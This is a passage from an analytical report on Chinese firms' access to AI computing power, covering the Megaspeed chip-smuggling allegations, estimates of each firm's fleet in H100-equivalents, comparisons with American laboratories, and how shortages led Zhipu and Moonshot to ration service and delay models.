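Megaspeed rents computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese companies, which was generally lawful before November 2026. It is also alleged to have sent chips to China. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that studies illicit trade, cites press reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports. Those imports contained at least 136,000 chips, according to a press investigation that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might be in China, in storage, or at sites that Nvidia did not visit.

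The company's assets rose about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion at the end of 2024, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). It had no revenue in 2023 and $294 million in 2024.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The US Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| February 2025 | Singapore begins investigating possible false declarations about servers |
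| May 2025 | The Commerce Department asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; US and Singaporean officials inspect the company and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang |
| August 2025 | Alice Huang leaves Megaspeed |
| 29 October 2026 | The New York Times reports that US intelligence agencies believe she passed information to Beijing |
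| 12 November 2026 | Jensen Huang resigns from Nvidia |
| 16 November 2026 | US officials publicly confirm a criminal investigation of Megaspeed |
| 23 November 2026 | Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang |

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has also said that investigators "debunked" the claims. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with the criminal investigation that the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department confirmed in a joint statement. But an open investigation does not prove the allegation, and by 17 November the US had announced no charges against Megaspeed and had not put it on the Entity List. On 12 November, the company promised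 to cooperate and said that a law firm would count all its chips.

Critics say the Commerce Department acted too slowly. 黃 cites a New York Times report that the department halted its inquiry and passed it to the Justice Department after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators and said senior Commerce officials had agreed to this. The department denied that those officials had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or had interfered in the case. Tang reported that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

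### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang resigned over his relationship with Alice Huang, to whom he is not related. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation* (Revell, Kazin and Betz, 2026) reports that he had acknowledged to Nvidia that the two had been intimate, and that the company had opened an internal investigation. ABC News reported that US officials suspected China had recruited her partly to influence Nvidia to make its best chips more available to Chinese firms. China denies this. According to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026), the Justice Department has not established that she was a Chinese agent, and Singapore's investigation of her did not concern espionage.

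The published reports connect Jensen Huang to a former executive of a company suspected of smuggling, but that connection is not evidence that he or Nvidia helped to smuggle chips. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or its secrets.

The board ruled out his return on 17 November but voted unanimously for it six days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). It said that input from senior US officials had left it confident that he posed no security risk. Nvidia is continuing the internal investigation. It has also set up a board committee on export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer. These changes, and Nvidia's decision that month to stop shipping even licensed H200s to China, could make it harder for suspicious buyers to get chips.

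### Allegations against DeepSeek

Few public cases identify the firms that ended up with smuggled chips. The most prominent allegation concerns DeepSeek. In December 2025 The Information reported that the company was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate the report and called such smuggling "farfetched". In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia. The location matters because DeepSeek could lawfully have rented the same chips in Malaysia.

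Both accounts came from unnamed people, and neither included evidence that outsiders could check. The official's claim has some credibility because the US government can draw on intelligence, but the administration also had an interest in attributing a Chinese company's success to American chips.

In an earlier dispute, a US official said in June 2025 that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s, and Nvidia answered that its review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 lists only H800s. Both statements could be true of V3 even if DeepSeek used H100s for other work.

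### What smuggled chips are worth to a large developer

Chinese firms have strong reasons to want Nvidia chips. CNAS counted 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 with known training hardware. Only two had been trained on Chinese chips.

Chips obtained without a licence are expensive, but firms can often afford them. Servers in the Supermicro case cost about $17,700 per H100-equivalent from the manufacturer. Epoch AI says resellers may charge 1.5 to 2 times the original price, which would bring the cost to roughly $27,000 to $35,000. At Huawei's September 2026 prices, matching an H100's arithmetic speed costs about $21,000 with Ascend 910C cards and $74,000 with 950DTs, excluding servers. A firm with existing CUDA software might reasonably pay more than the 910C price to avoid rewriting it.

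Getting enough chips is a bigger problem for a firm that wants to train a leading model. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A firm would need about 40 such orders to build a cluster of 10,000, and the servers might have different chips and network equipment. Some deals are larger. One reported order, for a Chinese electrical appliance company, contained 2,400 H100s, more chips than DeepSeek used to train V3. If the Supermicro allegations are true and most of the chips involved went to a few buyers, each buyer could have built a very large cluster.

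Maintenance adds to the cost. Nvidia does not service smuggled products, so the owner has to find a repair shop or buy replacements from the same unreliable market. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 has about 2,000 failures a year. If none of those chips could be repaired, replacing them would cost about 20% of the original purchase price each year.

These problems matter less for serving models, where each server can work alone. Smuggled chips are therefore most useful to firms that need only a few servers or want to add to a large legal stock. Big internet companies also risk being put on the Entity List and losing their legal supply, which gives them another reason to rent computing power abroad or buy chips from Huawei.

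### Smuggled, licensed and rented chips compared

| Source | H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 2024 and 2025 |
| H20s imported legally | about 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 |
| Licensed H200s delivered to the mainland | perhaps 50,000–60,000 | to early November 2026 |
| Capacity rented abroad | about 1 million | end of 2026 |
| Huawei's Ascend production | about 880,000 | 2026 |

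Even at the low end of Epoch AI's range, smugglers supplied at least three times as much computing power in 2025 as licensed H200s had added in mainland China by November 2026. Renting was probably a larger source than smuggling by the end of 2026, but both figures are uncertain enough that smuggling could have been larger. The smuggling estimate is also for 2025, and nobody has published a comparable one for 2026.

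The legal supply of chips affects demand for smuggled ones. Demand appeared to fall when Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, according to Epoch AI. Reuters reported that roughly 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, with almost as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling. Beijing could undercut the smugglers by letting those chips into mainland China. The November 2026 limits on renting may increase demand, because firms that lose capacity abroad will have more reason to buy smuggled chips at home.

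## Which Chinese firms have the most computing power

ByteDance probably has more AI computing power than any other Chinese firm. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei probably come next, with Baidu and DeepSeek well behind them. The other independent developers (Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun) mostly rent their computing power, and outsiders know little about how much they use. None of these companies publishes a list of its chips, so any ranking depends on reported orders, satellite images, leaks and financial accounts.

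### Converting a mixed fleet to H100-equivalents

A large firm may have A100s from 2021, H20s, Huawei Ascends and rented B200s, which differ too much in speed for a simple count to mean anything. Analysts therefore convert each type of chip to H100-equivalents and add up the results:

H100-equivalents = sum over chip types of (number of chips × speed of one chip / speed of an H100)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures computing power by speed in 8-bit arithmetic, or in 16-bit arithmetic for chips that don't support 8-bit numbers. The choice between the two rarely matters, because most of these chips run 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Using memory speed in the same formula gives a second measure, which better reflects how fast a fleet of chips can generate answers for users.

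| Chip | H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed | H100-equivalents by memory speed |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (40 GB) | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 1.19 |
| Alibaba's T-Head chips | 0.15 | not known |
| Baidu's Kunlun chips | 0.13 | not known |

The figures for Alibaba's and Baidu's chips are averages implied by ChinaTalk, which also counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s instead of 2.3.

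Ranking fleets by number of chips can give a different order than ranking them by total computing power. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had 60,000 chips in January 2025, including 30,000 H20s. Tencent's cluster in Japan has 15,000 B200s, each much more powerful than an H20.

| Fleet | By arithmetic speed | By memory speed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 estimate | 28,000 | 60,000 |
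| Tencent's cluster in Japan | 34,000 | 36,000 |

Tencent's cluster is about a fifth larger than DeepSeek's fleet in total arithmetic speed, but DeepSeek's fleet is two-thirds larger in total memory speed, more than half of which comes from its H20s. The rest of this section uses arithmetic speed because most published estimates do, though this understates the computing power of firms with many H20s.

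Neither measure accounts for software or for the time chips spend waiting for each other. Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the arithmetic speed of an Ascend 950DT, but Tech Buzz China estimates that it does eight to ten times as much work in training a leading model. Counting Ascends in H100-equivalents therefore overstates how much training they can do.

Estimates also differ in whether they count the chips a firm owns or the chips it uses. Epoch AI's ownership figures assign rented chips to the cloud company. If Moonshot rented 5,000 chips from Alibaba, an estimate based on ownership would count them under Alibaba, while one based on use would count them under Moonshot. Adding the two firms' figures from different types of estimate could therefore count the same chips twice.

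### The best estimates for each firm

The table gives the published or reported figures in H100-equivalents. Most cover only part of a firm's fleet.

| Firm | Owned, mainland China | Rented, mainland China | Rented, abroad | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 10,000 | up to 123,000 at one site | 82,000–90,000, planned | Financial Times, August 2026; Epoch AI, 2026; Wall Street Journal, March 2026 |
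| Huawei | 81,000 at one site | none reported | none reported | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Alibaba | up to 70,500 in its own chips | none reported | number unknown | Huxiu and ChinaTalk, 2026 |
| Tencent | 10,000, plus older chips | none reported | 34,000–38,000 | Financial Times, August 2026; press reports, December 2025 |
| Baidu | up to 25,800 in its own chips | none reported | none reported | ChinaTalk, 2026 |
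| DeepSeek | 20,000–33,000 | none reported | none confirmed | leaked investor meeting, July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | none reported | number unknown | number unknown | US official, July 2026 |
| Zhipu, MiniMax, StepFun | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | |

For several firms, orders and spending are more informative than these partial counts, but they are indirect evidence. A firm may not have received what it ordered, and capital spending also covers buildings and ordinary servers.

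| Firm | Indirect evidence |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | more than $5.6 billion committed to Ascends in 2026 |
| Alibaba | capital spending of 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in July–September 2026 |
| Tencent | capital spending of 59 billion yuan in April–June 2026, plus 51 billion in AI-related prepayments |
| Baidu | US approval for 43,000 chips, none shipped by May 2026 |
| DeepSeek | plan for 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, equal to 81,000 H100s |
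| Moonshot AI | $3.5 billion raised from investors in 2026 |
| Zhipu and MiniMax | together, less than a tenth of Anthropic's spending on computing power in one year |
| StepFun | none published |

The estimates in the first table add up to about 460,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the 4.6 million that the Institute for Progress expects Chinese firms to have at the end of 2026. The gaps between the named firms could therefore be much larger or smaller than they appear in the table.

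Several consistent pieces of evidence indicate that ByteDance has the most computing power. Its Ascend order would provide 240,000 to 320,000 H100-equivalents if it consists of 950PRs. Adding its H200s and the planned Malaysian cluster brings the total to between 330,000 and 410,000. The upper figure rises to about 530,000 if ByteDance also uses the whole Ascend site at Ulanqab and those chips are not part of the order. These estimates assume Huawei delivers everything, but leave out ByteDance's older Nvidia chips and any other capacity it rents abroad.

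Chinese firms may have access to a large amount of unrecorded computing power abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that China has remote access to between 600,000 and 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and it calls a cluster that ByteDance shares with Oracle in Johor the biggest variable in that estimate.

ByteDance also dominates the market for data-centre space. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that it occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of that space. China has more than 24 gigawatts of capacity, so ByteDance's share is almost 5 gigawatts. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that could power 3.7 million H100s, more than the Institute for Progress expects in all of mainland China. Much of the space must therefore hold ordinary servers or be waiting for chips. If ByteDance also had a fifth of the mainland's AI computing power,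 that would be about 720,000 H100-equivalents.

Alibaba probably has the second-most computing power, mainly because it has its own supply of chips. In March 2026 it disclosed that its chip subsidiary, T-Head, had delivered 470,000 accelerators in total, according to Huxiu. These chips train and run Alibaba's Qwen models and serve its cloud customers. Each is about as fast as an H20, so together they have less computing power than the cluster of 36,000 B200s that ByteDance plans in Malaysia. Alibaba also rents Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, but there is no published figure for how many.

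Tencent could have more computing power than Alibaba if its chip stockpile is large. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms bought about 116,000 H800s in total. Tencent said it was the first to order them, but ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek also bought some, so Tencent probably has tens of thousands at most. It may also have many H20s, since Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million of those.

Huawei's figure covers only its site at Horinger. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that the site has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI servers. Huawei rents out computing power and probably uses only part of the site for its own models. But it makes its own chips, so it could move up the ranking by keeping more of them.

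ChinaTalk estimates that Baidu's chip business has sold about 200,000 Kunlun chips. That total includes sales to other customers as well as to Baidu itself, so Baidu's figure in the table is an upper limit on its own Kunlun chips. The figure excludes the Nvidia chips Baidu has from before the controls, so its full fleet could be larger than the table suggests.

DeepSeek's range starts from the roughly 20,000 H-series chips reported in the leaked investor minutes. According to Tech Buzz China, Liang Wenfeng also told the investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he compared to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Huawei chips would add 8,000 to 13,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the chip model, unless the 20,000 already includes them. For training, they would match only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s by Tech Buzz China's ratio.

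Meituan may have a fleet nearly as large as DeepSeek's. It said it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China thinks these were Ascend 910Bs or similar chips, because Meituan said each had less memory than an H800. If so, together they were about as fast as 17,000 H100s.

Outsiders can estimate Zhipu's and MiniMax's computing power only very roughly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in one year as the two companies combined. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023, which implies about $7 billion in 2025. If the comparison is for that year, Zhipu and MiniMax together spent less than about $700 million, which would rent at most about 40,000 H100s all year at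 $2 an hour each.

The size of a firm's published models is a poor guide to how much computing power it has. Epoch AI examined documents from Zhipu's and MiniMax's stock-market listings and found that the two firms spent only a minority of their research computing budgets on final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other development work.

### What separates the largest firms from the rest

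The most obvious difference between the firms is money. Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that ByteDance had increased its planned capital spending for the year and given a larger share of it to Chinese chips. Moonshot's $3.5 billion fundraising round, by contrast, was less than half of what Alibaba spent on equipment and buildings in a single quarter.

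Moonshot's $3.5 billion would buy about 50,000 B200s at the cost per chip of ByteDance's Malaysian cluster. Together they would be as fast as 115,000 H100s, several times DeepSeek's reported fleet. Moonshot could not spend all the money on chips because it also has to pay staff and serve users, but its main difficulty is finding a seller that can legally supply it.

Even rich firms have been unable to spend as much as they wanted. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* found that Tencent's capital spending fell in 2025 because it could not get enough AI chips. Alibaba had its own chips and better access than Tencent to data centres abroad. Cash also became tighter in 2026. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left after capital spending in 2025, but spent 16 billion yuan more than they brought in during the first half of 2026.

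Large buyers can also reserve supplies ahead of smaller firms, as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent did by paying deposits for Huawei's new chips. ByteDance later signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the memory maker CXMT, which already had a long-term deal with Tencent, according to Tech Buzz China. Tencent accounted for about 84% of the chip designer Enflame's revenue in 2025, which gives Enflame a strong reason to serve Tencent first.

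Some firms also have US approval to import chips themselves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS records whose named buyers include a game company and carmakers, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax. BYD, one of the carmakers, had approval for 4,000 chips, equal to a fifth of DeepSeek's reported Nvidia fleet.

The records end on 11 May 2026, so BIS may have approved some of these developers since then. Without BIS approval, DeepSeek could not buy H200s, even with the permission Beijing gave it in July. The other developers may not have wanted licences, since they mostly rent computing power.

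DeepSeek's close work with Huawei has probably helped it get scarce Ascend chips. The state can also direct computing power to the firms it favours, partly because state-owned telecom operators still own a third of China's data-centre capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Beijing bans foreign chips in new state-funded data centres, so the computing power firms get this way comes mainly from Ascends and similar hardware.

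A state shareholder is less clearly useful. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Chinese company to government bodies, yet Moonshot reportedly turned to South-East Asia for Blackwell chips. The report also found that Tencent had invested in all five leading model developers it examined. These stakes give Tencent a reason to help the developers, but Tencent has said that it puts its own needs first when chips are short.

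Some developers want to depend less on the companies they rent computing power from. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that DeepSeek and MiniMax were hiring people to work on their own data centres.

Being on the Entity List hurts a firm most when it has no chips of its own. Huawei and Zhipu are both on the list, but Huawei has its own chip business, while Zhipu must rely on Chinese suppliers and on foreign cloud companies that run its models. The list can also restrict companies that rent computing power to Chinese firms. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* notes that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian organisations. Their Chinese customers can no longer count on them for newer hardware.

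These factors put the firms in three rough tiers. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei have either money and several sources of supply, or output from their own chip factories. Baidu and DeepSeek have substantial fleets of chips but fewer ways to expand them quickly. Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun depend mainly on renting from others. The November 2026 limits on renting could widen the gap.

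### Comparison with American laboratories

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used for research, training and serving models at the end of 2025. The table shows those estimates beside the figures for China.

| Developer or group | H100-equivalents | Range | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | December 2025 |
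| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | December 2025 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | December 2025 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | December 2025 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | December 2025 |
| ByteDance, if all orders arrive | no central estimate | 330,000–530,000 | 2026 |
| DeepSeek | no central estimate | 20,000–33,000 | July 2026 |
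| All Chinese firms | 2,800,000 | 1,800,000–4,800,000 | early 2026 |

The ranges for the American developers and for China as a whole are 90% ranges, but those for ByteDance and DeepSeek only show how the result changes with different readings of the reports.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 50 to 90 times as much computing power as DeepSeek reportedly had seven months later. At the end of 2023, OpenAI already had 103,000 H100-equivalents, at least three times DeepSeek's 2026 fleet. ByteDance's range is close to the 386,000 that OpenAI had at the end of 2024, which would put China's largest AI company about two years behind OpenAI.

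The comparison makes ByteDance look larger than it should, because its total includes chips used to recommend videos or serve cloud customers, while Epoch AI excludes such uses from its figures for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory. Google as a whole owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which is more than the upper end of ChinaTalk's range for all Chinese firms.

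Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American companies so far, but Epoch's researchers believe each of the five in the table had more computing power than any developer not listed there in 2025 and 2026. If they are right, ByteDance was below SpaceXAI's 615,000 at the end of 2025, which fits the rough estimate here.

China's total is uncertain too. ChinaTalk estimated it at 2.8 million by counting chips, and a second ChinaTalk article reached the same number by estimating how much work China's AI systems do. The agreement is only limited support for that number, because the second method assumes that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

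American companies also spend far more than Chinese ones. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You, while Alibaba's total capital spending in the same quarter was $7.6 billion. The two sums are not fully comparable, because Anthropic mostly rents its computing power and Alibaba buys equipment that lasts for years. Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, about 17% of the roughly $800 billion it estimates for American data centres.

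Chinese firms may fall further behind in 2027. Rhodium Group estimates that the United States will then have six to seven times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use. If Washington strictly enforces limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, the ratio rises to twelve. Under those controls, the ratio could be anywhere from five to seventeen by 2030, depending mainly on how many chips Chinese factories can make.

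## What a shortage of computing power does to a firm

A firm short of computing power has to divide what it has between answering users and training its next model. Answering users brings in money now, but those users may leave once a rival has a better model. If the firm turns users away to train, it loses revenue that could have paid for more chips.

Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, Bloomberg reported. He said OpenAI, by contrast, could devote a great deal of its computing power to next-generation research. Alibaba has its own chips and data centres, so smaller developers probably face a harder choice between serving customers and doing research.

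Zhipu's accounts show how fast demand for serving can grow. Zhipu, now named Z.AI, reported in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) that its platform was processing more than 40 times as many tokens in late August as at the start of the year. The cost of producing each token fell by 80%. If cost is a fair guide to chip use, serving still needed about eight times as much computing power (40 × 0.2 = 8).

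### Nvidia chips for training, Chinese chips for serving

Firms that have both Nvidia and Chinese chips tend to train models on the Nvidia chips and serve users with the Chinese ones. Tencent was planning this split in 2023, and Beijing asked for the same split when it allowed some H200 imports in 2026.

Tech Buzz China's estimates help explain the practice. They imply that one of Nvidia's B300-class chips does the serving work of three to five Ascends, but the training work of eight to ten. Suppose a firm has 1,000 of these Nvidia chips and 4,000 Ascends, and the ratios are four for serving and nine for training. The table expresses the work done in Nvidia chips:

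| | Serving | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips train, Ascends serve | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ascends train, Nvidia chips serve | 1,000 | 444 |

The firm can serve the same number of users either way, but it does more than twice as much training if it trains on the Nvidia chips.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts in November 2026 that Chinese chip suppliers could fully support inference, according to 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026). James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said that Chinese chips were producing far more tokens than Tencent had imagined a year earlier. Both had reason to reassure shareholders, but Zhipu's experience supports their claim that Chinese chips are good enough for inference.

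Zhipu served GLM-5.3-Flash, a model it released in August, entirely on Chinese chips. It tripled the performance of the same hardware by rewriting its software. It also says that, for programming tasks, a token from these chips now costs about as much as one from common imported chips. The main difficulty was the Chinese chips' limited memory, especially when users sent prompts of up to a million tokens.

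This division of work protects training only while the Chinese chips can handle all the users. When demand exceeds their capacity, the firm has to take Nvidia chips away from training or limit what its users can do.

### Rationing and price rises at Zhipu

Zhipu sells access to its GLM models in two main ways. Companies can connect their software to the models through an API and pay per token, while programmers can subscribe to the GLM Coding Plan. Subscriptions are risky during a shortage because customers can use more computing power without necessarily paying more.

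In January 2026 Zhipu's existing subscribers were having trouble with the service. The company responded by limiting new sign-ups to 20% of their existing level, according to China Economic Review's *Computing constraints force Z.ai to restrict sign-ups for new AI product*. On 12 February it raised Coding Plan prices by 30% to 60% and API prices by 67% to 100%, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026).

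These measures were not enough. When Zhipu launched GLM-5 that month, customers used up nearly all its spare computing power within the week, and Zhipu temporarily stopped selling the Coding Plan, Huxiu reported. The company publicly asked for partners that could supply more computing power.

Zhipu reopened sales on 31 July at higher prices and was bringing more than 50,000 additional Chinese chips into use, according to TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026). It also began to measure subscribers' use in credits, charging fewer at quiet times, which encourages programmers to move heavy work to hours when chips would otherwise be idle. By late August Zhipu was serving users from a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips.

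Lack of money does not explain why Zhipu ran out of computing power. At the end of 2025 it had 2.3 billion yuan in cash and 5.2 billion in unused bank credit, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, issued under its former company name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. It then raised 4.5 billion yuan by listing in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. The three sums together were almost four times what it spent on research and development in 2025.

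Even in an open market, no company could install tens of thousands of chips in a week. Zhao Lidong, who runs the chip designer Enflame, said in January that computing power was short worldwide, but especially in China (崔, 2026, *算力资源紧张，国产AI如何补上“关键一环”*). Export controls are therefore more likely to explain why Zhipu's shortage lasted for months than why it began.

The shortage made it easier for Zhipu to charge more. By late August its average API price had roughly doubled since the start of the year. The gross margin of its API business rose from 18.9% in 2025 to 24.6% in the first half of 2026, although CnTechPost warned that rising computing costs could make a developer lose more money as it grew. The company still lost 2.1 billion yuan in that half-year, mainly because it spent more than twice its revenue on research and development.

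Prices are an unreliable measure of scarcity. In August, *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) reported that leading Chinese developers were raising prices. The same month, The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* named Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot among the firms cutting them. A firm can cut prices during a shortage if it has a more efficient model or is willing to lose money to gain users. Zhipu priced GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2, an older and larger model. A cheap, small model also reduces the need for chips by drawing routine requests away from the large one.

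Moonshot ran short of computing power within days of releasing Kimi K3 in July. It stopped accepting new subscribers and promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added capacity. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

Many users also found K3 slower than the best American models. One reason may be its size, since its 2.8 trillion weights would fill the memory of 20 H200s at one byte per weight. Another may be that Moonshot served more users at once on each chip.

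### Delayed and smaller training runs

Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November 2026 but missed the date. Reuters reported that Zhipu then hoped to finish it by the end of the year (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One source told Reuters that the new American limits on rented computing power could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

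The limits probably did not cause the original delay, because they took effect only on 19 November. The source blamed the delay partly on American developers getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. A developer that can no longer use distillation has to find other training data or produce it with its own models, which takes more computing power.

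Moonshot depends more directly on foreign chips. The Information described Nvidia chips abroad as decisive for developing Kimi K3, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, and people familiar with its plans told Reuters that losing all foreign capacity could stretch the gap between releases to a year or more. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027.

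That forecast allows a rough estimate of how much Moonshot relies on foreign capacity. If computing takes up all six months between models, stretching the gap to twelve months would mean Moonshot had lost half its training capacity. If three of the six months go to preparation that cannot be sped up, the computing would take nine months instead of three, which would mean Moonshot had lost two-thirds of its capacity.

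Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to a report by The Information cited in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026). The length of the deal is unknown, but $150 million would have rented about 2,400 B300 chips for a year at the late-November market price of $7.19 an hour per chip.

The company has also rented more capacity in Europe and intends to discuss training on Chinese chips. Neither is an easy replacement, because the American limit also applies in Europe and changing hardware can be risky, as DeepSeek found when it failed to train R2 on Ascend chips in 2025.

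Tencent, which has far more chips, also expects its next Hunyuan model to be delayed. According to leaked, unconfirmed minutes of DeepSeek's investor meeting, Liang Wenfeng called computing power China's biggest disadvantage in AI.

A developer can also improve an existing model instead of training a larger one. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has the same design and number of weights as GLM-5.2. Zhipu spent a month on further post-training, and says the new model completed over 50% more of the programming tasks in an internal test. GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released in November while GLM-5.5 was late, also builds on an existing model, with 750 billion weights.

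Zhipu presents its focus on post-training as the better use of its resources, since post-training currently brings the largest gains. The company's own test supports that view, but Zhipu also says in its filing that it aims for the best model possible "under current data and compute constraints". It expects to need a larger base model once it has exhausted the gains from post-training.

New designs can also limit the computing power needed for training. GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion weights for each token, and Zhipu trained it on about 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that takes about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3 needed in 2024. Zhipu says GLM-5.3-Flash outperforms GLM-5.2.

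### Renting from competitors

Zhipu lists its reliance on outside suppliers of computing power as a business risk. In 2024 it mainly leased equipment, which gave it the use of particular machines for a fixed time. In 2025 it mostly bought computing as a service, and its capital spending fell by 84%. This was more flexible while capacity was easy to find, but it probably left Zhipu more exposed to its suppliers' prices and shortages in 2026.

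Many of these suppliers also compete with the developers, and Tencent puts its own needs first when chips are short. Any tenant may have to wait during a shortage, so a cloud company can hold back a competitor even without treating it unfairly.

But the cloud companies also profit when the developers do well. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all added GLM-5 to their services within a day of its release, according to Zhipu. 卫夕指北 reported Lau as saying that WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI assistant for office work, had become the largest customer of nearly all the Chinese models with published weights. Tencent can therefore be a developer's shareholder, cloud provider, customer and competitor at the same time. This gives it reasons to keep the developer in business, but also a lot of influence over how much the developer can grow.

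Revenue-sharing deals with foreign clouds, like those Zhipu announced in September, reduce this dependence on Chinese competitors. Zhipu was already exploring such deals by March, soon after it ran out of capacity. But Zhipu then depends on the foreign clouds to reach the customers it serves through them.

Liu and Osawa report in *China’s AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* that Zhipu is also considering designing its own chip. Zhipu already uses more than 100,000 Chinese chips, so it might buy enough custom chips to recover the design cost. But a 3 billion yuan design would cost almost as much as all of Zhipu's research and development in 2025.

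### Developers that stopped training the largest models

01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped trying to train the largest models in early 2025. Much of its training team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba Cloud, and the company focused on smaller models and business software. Baichuan, another well-funded start-up, narrowed its work to medicine and built its M2 medical model on one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

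A lack of chips was probably not 01.AI's main reason for changing course. Lee told Bloomberg in November 2023 that the company had stockpiled enough chips for the foreseeable future, partly with borrowed money. In 2024 it said it had used about 2,000 chips and spent $3 million to train Yi-Lightning, which ranked among the top ten models on a public leaderboard. When the company changed course, Lee argued that only large companies could afford to keep training the biggest models.

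Export controls may have contributed to 01.AI and Baichuan's decisions to stop building their own large models by making chips more expensive and future supplies less certain. But start-ups also had less to gain from building such models once DeepSeek and Alibaba were giving away good ones. Zhipu and Moonshot continued under the same controls, so the controls cannot alone explain why the other two stopped.

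### Whether computing power decides rank
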